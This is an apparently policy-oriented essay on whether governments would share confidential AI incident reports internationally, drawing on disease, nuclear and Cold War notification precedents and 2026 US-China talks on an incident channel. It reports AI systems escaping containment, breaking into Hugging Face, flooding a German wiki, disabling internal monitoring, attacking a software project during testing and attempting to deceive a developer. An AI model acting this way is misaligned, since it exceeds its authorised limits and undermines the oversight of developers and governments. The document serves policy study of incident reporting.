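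Publication suits this field because importing countries need the information to decide, within days, whether to stop a shipment of cattle or meat. But import bans also penalize the country that reports the disease. In January 2025 Germany confirmed its first case of foot-and-mouth disease since 1988, in a small herd of water buffalo near Berlin, and Britain, South Korea and others banned imports of German meat. After the United States found its first case of mad cow disease in December 2003, its beef exports fell by about 80% in 2004.

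A government could therefore save its farmers a lot of money by looking less carefully for outbreaks or waiting for another test. Nobody knows how many outbreaks governments have hidden for this reason, because there are no notices for the ones they hid successfully.

Several rules encourage honest reporting of animal disease. Importing countries can limit a ban to the affected region if the exporting country shows it has contained the disease. Many governments pay farmers for animals they have to kill, so farmers have less reason to hide sick ones. Countries can also earn an official disease-free status that helps them export, and they risk losing it if their reporting proves unreliable.

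Reporting an outbreak of human disease can also hurt the country that reports it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on November 24, 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The Independent Panel had warned six months earlier that health officials "only see downsides from drawing attention to an outbreak".

A similar problem could arise with AI. If a country reported that a model had escaped and other countries responded by banning the developer's products, the reporting government would have a reason to keep the next incident quiet. That incentive could be strong because a few companies in a few countries build most of the leading models. Other governments could weaken it by restricting only the affected model and lifting the restrictions once an independent reviewer had checked the fix.

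### The four features compared

An international alert depends on countries sharing a common threshold for reporting and on a body that can receive their reports in confidence. That body also needs some power to publish even when a government objects, and a way to detect events without relying on the country concerned.

| | Human disease | Nuclear accidents | Animal disease | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
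| Common threshold | Yes, the four-question test | Yes, a release that could affect another country | Yes, a list of diseases and rules for new ones | No, the EU and the US states use different definitions |
| Body that receives reports in confidence | WHO | IAEA | No, notices are public | The AI Office for the EU, but no worldwide body |
| Power to publish over a government's objection | Partial, mainly by declaring an emergency | None in the Convention | No clear power | None |
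| Detection without the country concerned | Strong, through news, travellers and other governments | Strong for large releases | Moderate, through news and tests on imports | Partial, through victims, researchers and journalists |

The third feature is the weakest everywhere. Governments have given international organisations confidential information but kept most of the control over its release. Independent detection partly makes up for this. Soviet permission to publish hardly mattered once Swedish detectors had picked up the fallout, and WHO could write about Wuhan because the news was already public.

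AI incidents are much harder for outsiders to detect. Radiation drifts across borders and infected people travel, but a model that disables its monitoring inside a company may leave evidence only in the company's logs. Nobody has an equivalent of the Forsmark radiation detector for incidents that stay on a developer's own network. Outsiders found the German wiki incident because OpenAI's agents had left thousands of messages on a public site. A victim can also detect an attack without knowing that an AI model carried it out, as Hugging Face did at first.

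### What would a common threshold for AI cover?

The disease test suggests how governments could write a common threshold. The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets the second criterion, that an event be unusual, because nothing like it had happened before. The risk of international spread was also high, since agents with internet access could attack servers in any country. Meeting those two criteria would have been enough to require a report, even though California said the event did not qualify under its law. The takeover of the German wiki would probably have required a report too, because it was unusual and an American company's agents disrupted a site in another country.

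But almost any incident involving an AI agent on the internet could cross a border. If governments copied the test unchanged, the answer to the question about international spread would nearly always be yes, and any unusual event would then qualify. They would need a narrower question, such as whether the model had reached a system abroad or whether developers in other countries used the same faulty safeguard.

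### The OECD's monitor and reporting framework

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the closest thing AI has to WHO's search for outbreaks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs it. Software collects news articles about AI from around the world, groups those about the same event and classifies them. The OECD defines an *AI incident* as an event that has caused harm and an *AI hazard* as one that could plausibly do so. The monitor therefore includes near misses that neither the EU nor California requires companies to report, if a journalist has written about them.

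Its entry on the Hugging Face break-in, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, shows the limits of this method. An AI system wrote the summary and classified the break-in as an incident for disrupting "critical infrastructure", though the entry lists the types of harm as economic and reputational. Fischer and Presta doubted that the break-in met the EU's definition, which also covers such disruption. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view or that of its member countries.

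WHO's analysts also start from news reports, but they then ask a government whether the story is true, and the government has 24 hours to answer. The OECD cannot require a reply from a government or a developer. Its monitor collects public information about incidents and makes it easier to find, but it would not have picked up the wiki takeover until researchers published their account.

The OECD also published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include the harm, who suffered it and the AI system involved. If regulators in different countries used it, they could compare reports and notice that the same fault had appeared in several places. The European Commission said in September 2025 that it wanted to align its own reporting approach with the framework and the monitor. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't create an organisation to receive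 reports.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network to connect these institutes. The nine are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has focused on research and joint tests, and its founding documents do not require members to tell one another about incidents.

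The institutes could still serve as national contacts, as health offices do for WHO. They employ people who understand the technology, and some have already studied serious incidents, as the UK institute did after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during its own test. An institute in London could probably understand a technical warning from Tokyo faster than a general emergency agency could.

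But under the three American laws, incident reports go to state offices outside the network. The EU's AI Office is the only body in the network that also receives mandatory incident reports, and Article 78 of the AI Act restricts what it can share outside the EU. Before the institutes could warn one another about American incidents, the states would have to send their reports to the federal government, which they may do but mostly don't have to.

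## Could a confidential report lead to international action?

A confidential incident report that reaches a national government could lead to international action. Officials could use it to change a leader's mind, pass it privately to a rival government, add it to a shared scientific assessment, or publish it later to persuade other countries. Governments have tried each of these approaches to other dangers, with mixed results.

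### Persuading a leader in secret

In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the decisions that would turn a conventional war in Europe into a nuclear one. The exercise, Able Archer 83, used no real weapons, but American intelligence later reported that Soviet units in East Germany had loaded nuclear bombs onto some aircraft. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, told his handlers that Moscow was watching for signs of a surprise attack.

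The British government acted on these warnings without the public knowing. Its intelligence chiefs described the Soviet fears in a secret paper in March 1984, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told officials to work out urgently how to raise the matter with Washington. They drafted a proposal for NATO to tell Moscow in advance about exercises that simulated nuclear war.

Historians dispute the effect on President Ronald Reagan. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should reassure them, but he did not mention Able Archer. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech calling for talks with Moscow. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the war scare helped cause this change.

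The main secret assessments came after the speech, so it is hard to credit them for it. In May 1984, US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not really expect a war. The CIA's director sent Reagan a more worried memo in June. Reagan also had public reasons to fear nuclear war. A month before the Able Archer exercise, he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". Jack Matlock, his adviser on the Soviet Union, said the administration had been planning a softer approach before the exercise.

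Experts still disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger", and criticised the 1984 estimates as overconfident. The government kept the report secret until 2015. The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders had not feared an imminent attack. Analysts could not agree on what had happened even with information from spies and satellites, and a president reading a few sentences from an AI developer would have far less evidence.

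### A private channel between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in the early 1970s to keep accidents from turning into war. They published the texts but kept most of what they told each other private.

The 1971 agreement dealt with nuclear accidents. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes had spread radioactive material. When the two countries began talks on limiting nuclear arms in 1969, they found that both wanted to reduce the chance of an accidental war. Under the agreement, each had to notify the other immediately of:

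- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, if it could create a risk of war;
- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of war.

Each also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave its territory in the other country's direction. Urgent messages would go over the hotline the two governments had set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

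There appears to be no public record of either country reporting a nuclear weapons accident under the agreement. In November 1979, computers at the US missile-warning centre showed a massive Soviet attack because training data had been loaded by mistake. Staff found the error within minutes. American newspapers reported the false alarm, and within days the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who had apparently learned of it from the press, complained privately to President Carter. Washington could argue that an error corrected so quickly created no risk of war and needed no notification. A country could use the same argument to avoid reporting an AI incident through a channel reserved for "serious" ones.

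The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 has a better record. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed near an American aircraft carrier a year later. The agreement required both navies to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. They exchanged information about collisions through naval attachés and met privately every year to review the incidents.

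In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but the meetings also continued when relations were bad. The naval officers who ran them could discuss a captain's mistake without having to defend it in the newspapers. The agreement could not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters.

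Both navies had also usually been present at an incident, so neither could easily deny it, and each could check the other's account against its own logs. AI officials would often lack this advantage. If an American model attacked a server in China, both countries would hold some of the evidence, but China would have to rely on what the Americans chose to say if the model disabled a monitor inside its developer's offices.

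### Pooling many reports

Governments could send confidential reports to a scientific body that would combine them and publish its findings without revealing who had reported what. Combining the reports could help because an incident that may look like a fluke on its own can suggest a trend when there are many similar ones.

Chemical companies did something similar for the ozone layer. From the 1970s, manufacturers gave an accounting firm their production figures for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The firm added them up, and the industry published only the totals. Scientists used these to estimate how much CFC had reached the atmosphere and to model the damage. An international scientific assessment followed in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

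Pooled company data therefore contributed to one of the most successful environmental treaties, but so did publicity. British scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and the news alarmed people worldwide. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators did not rely on the hole, because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. Still, the public alarm may have made politicians more willing to accept a deal.

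AI incident reports would be harder to pool than CFC production figures, which are ordinary business records. Incident reports describe failures, and companies have more reason to leave those out. The CFC totals also mostly excluded Soviet and Chinese production. A similar gap would matter more for AI, since China has several leading developers.

The *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations scientific panel on AI, created in 2025, could both use evidence from confidential incident reports. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 countries, reviews published research on the risks of advanced AI. Neither it nor the panel can require a government to hand over its confidential reports. An accounting firm or similar intermediary could collect the reports and remove the developers' names, but this would give developers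 limited protection because there are so few of them.

### Publishing the evidence to win support

A government can also keep a report secret at first and then publish it when it wants other countries to act. In late 2021, the United States privately warned its allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. France and Germany doubted the warning. From December, American officials also publicly released intelligence, including an estimate that Russia was planning to use up to 175,000 troops. Commercial satellite photographs let outsiders check the troop build-up.

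Publishing US intelligence did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but it helped allies prepare, and they imposed severe sanctions within days. The private warnings had been less persuasive, partly because many Europeans remembered Iraq. In February 2003, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, had presented intelligence to the UN Security Council as evidence that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors found no stockpiles. A government that publishes selected evidence can mislead other countries, so they will want some way to check it.

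AI has a recent example, although the evidence came from a company's public report rather than a confidential one. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic released a 154-page report alleging that Chinese developers had been sending sensitive user data to its Claude models. China's internet regulator began investigating two of the developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Caixin (2026), a Chinese news outlet, reported that China's commerce ministry had dismissed as baseless a related American accusation that Chinese companies were copying US models by training on their answers.

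So the Chinese government rejected the foreign accusation of copying, which would have embarrassed China and might have helped the US government justify restrictions. It investigated the other foreign claim, which concerned its own citizens' data and which its officials could check by examining the companies' records.

### Why secret reports may not be enough

Critics of confidential reporting can argue that it makes it harder to build the domestic support that international action needs. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of senators, and expensive limits on AI would need public support in any democracy. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended most nuclear tests above ground, passed the Senate by 80 votes to 19 after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout in milk. People cannot campaign about an AI incident if it is kept secret from them. Focusing-event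 theory suggests that a secret report also leaves supporters of existing policy in control of the discussion.

A rival may also disbelieve a private warning. In March 2024, American officials warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, and the US embassy published an alert about concerts. President Vladimir Putin dismissed Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall. If the United States told China that a new training method made models uncontrollable, Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans only wanted them to stop using it.

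The government that receives a report may also prefer to keep the information for itself. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying for more than five years, according to The Washington Post. It told Microsoft only after learning that someone might have stolen its tools. Hackers later published the method, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. A government could be just as tempted to keep an AI incident report secret. A description of how a model broke into a well-defended network is a warning about loss of control, but an intelligence agency could also use it to attack that network.

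Competition between the two largest AI powers strengthens this objection. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). An official who believes this will hesitate to tell Beijing about an accident that reveals what an unreleased American model can do.

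### How far the objections can be answered

Some international agreements need little public support. American presidents put both the 1971 and the 1972 agreements into force without a Senate vote, and neither agreement required anyone to give up a weapon. An AI incident channel would be similarly easy to agree to. But a duty to notify another country is much easier to accept than a limit on how fast companies may build new models, so these precedents support only modest agreements.

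Governments can also keep evidence secret at first and publish it later. In October 1962, President Kennedy discussed photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba with his advisers for six days before telling the public. His government then showed the photographs at the United Nations, and countries in the Americas backed its naval blockade. Kennedy also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement. An AI authority could similarly take time to check a report before publishing the evidence, provided that someone can eventually make it publish.

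Rival governments sometimes believe private warnings. In December 2017, the CIA told Russia about a planned attack in St Petersburg, Russian police arrested the suspects, and Putin called President Trump to thank him. Police could test that warning by finding the people it identified. A government could similarly test, within hours, a claim that widely used software fails to contain AI agents, but it could test a claim that an unreleased American model had tried to deceive its developer only if the developer gave it access to the logs or the model.

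A state might keep a danger secret to gain an advantage. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the software flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had waited or whether it had used them first. A country has a much stronger reason to warn others about a danger that threatens its own systems as much as its rival's, such as an agent that copies itself across the internet, than about a fault that only its rival has.

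### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries began talks on AI safety before the best-known incidents of 2026. At a summit in Beijing in May, their delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder. The incident channel came up in September, after the public had learned of several escapes.

- **September 20.** Bessent says the United States has proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The proposal leaves out US restrictions on chip exports, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported.
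- **September 25 and 26.** After a summit in Washington, both governments publish statements agreeing to set up the channel.
- **October 3.** Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and thinks Beijing would agree, writes Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.
- **November 10.** In a speech, Bessent says the two sides have agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents.
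- **November 12.** The countries are still developing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).
- **November 19.** Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen.

Bessent's October remark is odd, since the two governments had announced an agreement a week earlier. He may have given the interview before the announcement, or he may have meant a detailed procedure for using the channel.

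The September statements are the firmest evidence of a commitment. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and promises a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The quoted passages don't define an incident or set a deadline for opening the channel. A few hours before the White House released its version, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Even with the later statements, either government could drop the plan without breaking a treaty.

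The Shenzhen summit in November added little in writing. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump publicly opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for safety cooperation. Washington had tightened export restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

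The next day, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

| Commitment | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
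| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments' September statements | Any duty to act on what they discuss |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September statements | Which incidents count, who sends the notice and how soon |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's November speech | A published text |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks in Shenzhen | What the guardrails are |
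| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | A published text |

### What would the channel carry?

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would tell the other. Bessent gave some hints when, according to Brown, he told Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and people outside governments who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

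Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably not have qualified. The agents that filled a German wiki with messages did not affect American or Chinese national security. The Hugging Face break-in is a closer case, because Chinese developers distribute many of their models through the site, and tampering with them could have harmed users in China. But Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models, so American officials could have decided that China didn't need to know.

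The channel also depends on what each government knows. A California report would reach Beijing only if state officials forwarded it to federal officials, who judged it serious and decided to share it. The federal government's own reporting system relies on developers' cooperation. EU institutions are not part of the channel, so the AI Office could not use it directly.

No public source shows that the channel was working by early December 2026 or that either government had used it. If they had used it successfully, they might not say so. Such a channel may be most useful in a crisis, when a quick message could persuade a rival that an attack by a runaway model was an accident. That would be a benefit even if the channel never led to a treaty.

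### Has a confidential report led to any of this?

The known international steps of 2026 followed public events or had other causes. The Beijing talks in May came before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted them. Bessent credited China's growing interest partly to the case in which Moonshot's Kimi model sent Chinese data to Anthropic. Anthropic had described that case in its public report ten days before he announced the proposed channel. His account may flatter American policy, and Chinese officials have not confirmed it, but the investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that the report got Beijing's attention.

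European leaders have also cited public incidents. According to Uuk, the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November, after voters' concerns about AI and data centres helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She said incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and will probably happen again. Three civil society groups have asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

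The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI is the closest to a counterexample, because the office opened it after finding OpenAI's notification of the break-in insufficient. The office might not have asked for more if OpenAI had only made a public statement. But the break-in was already front-page news, and the investigation enforces EU law without committing any other government to act. In the United States, Anthropic reported some of its models' unintended actions to the government itself, but no published account links such a report to the talks with China.

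A secret report may have influenced one of these governments without anyone outside knowing. The American review of Able Archer took 25 years to become public. In a policy memo on the Hugging Face break-in, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien suggest a faster way to get at least part of the answer. They want Congress to ask AI developers how many times their internal models acted outside authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those events they disclosed to a government, the people affected or the public. Congress could also ask the officials who received the reports the same question, and which other governments they told.
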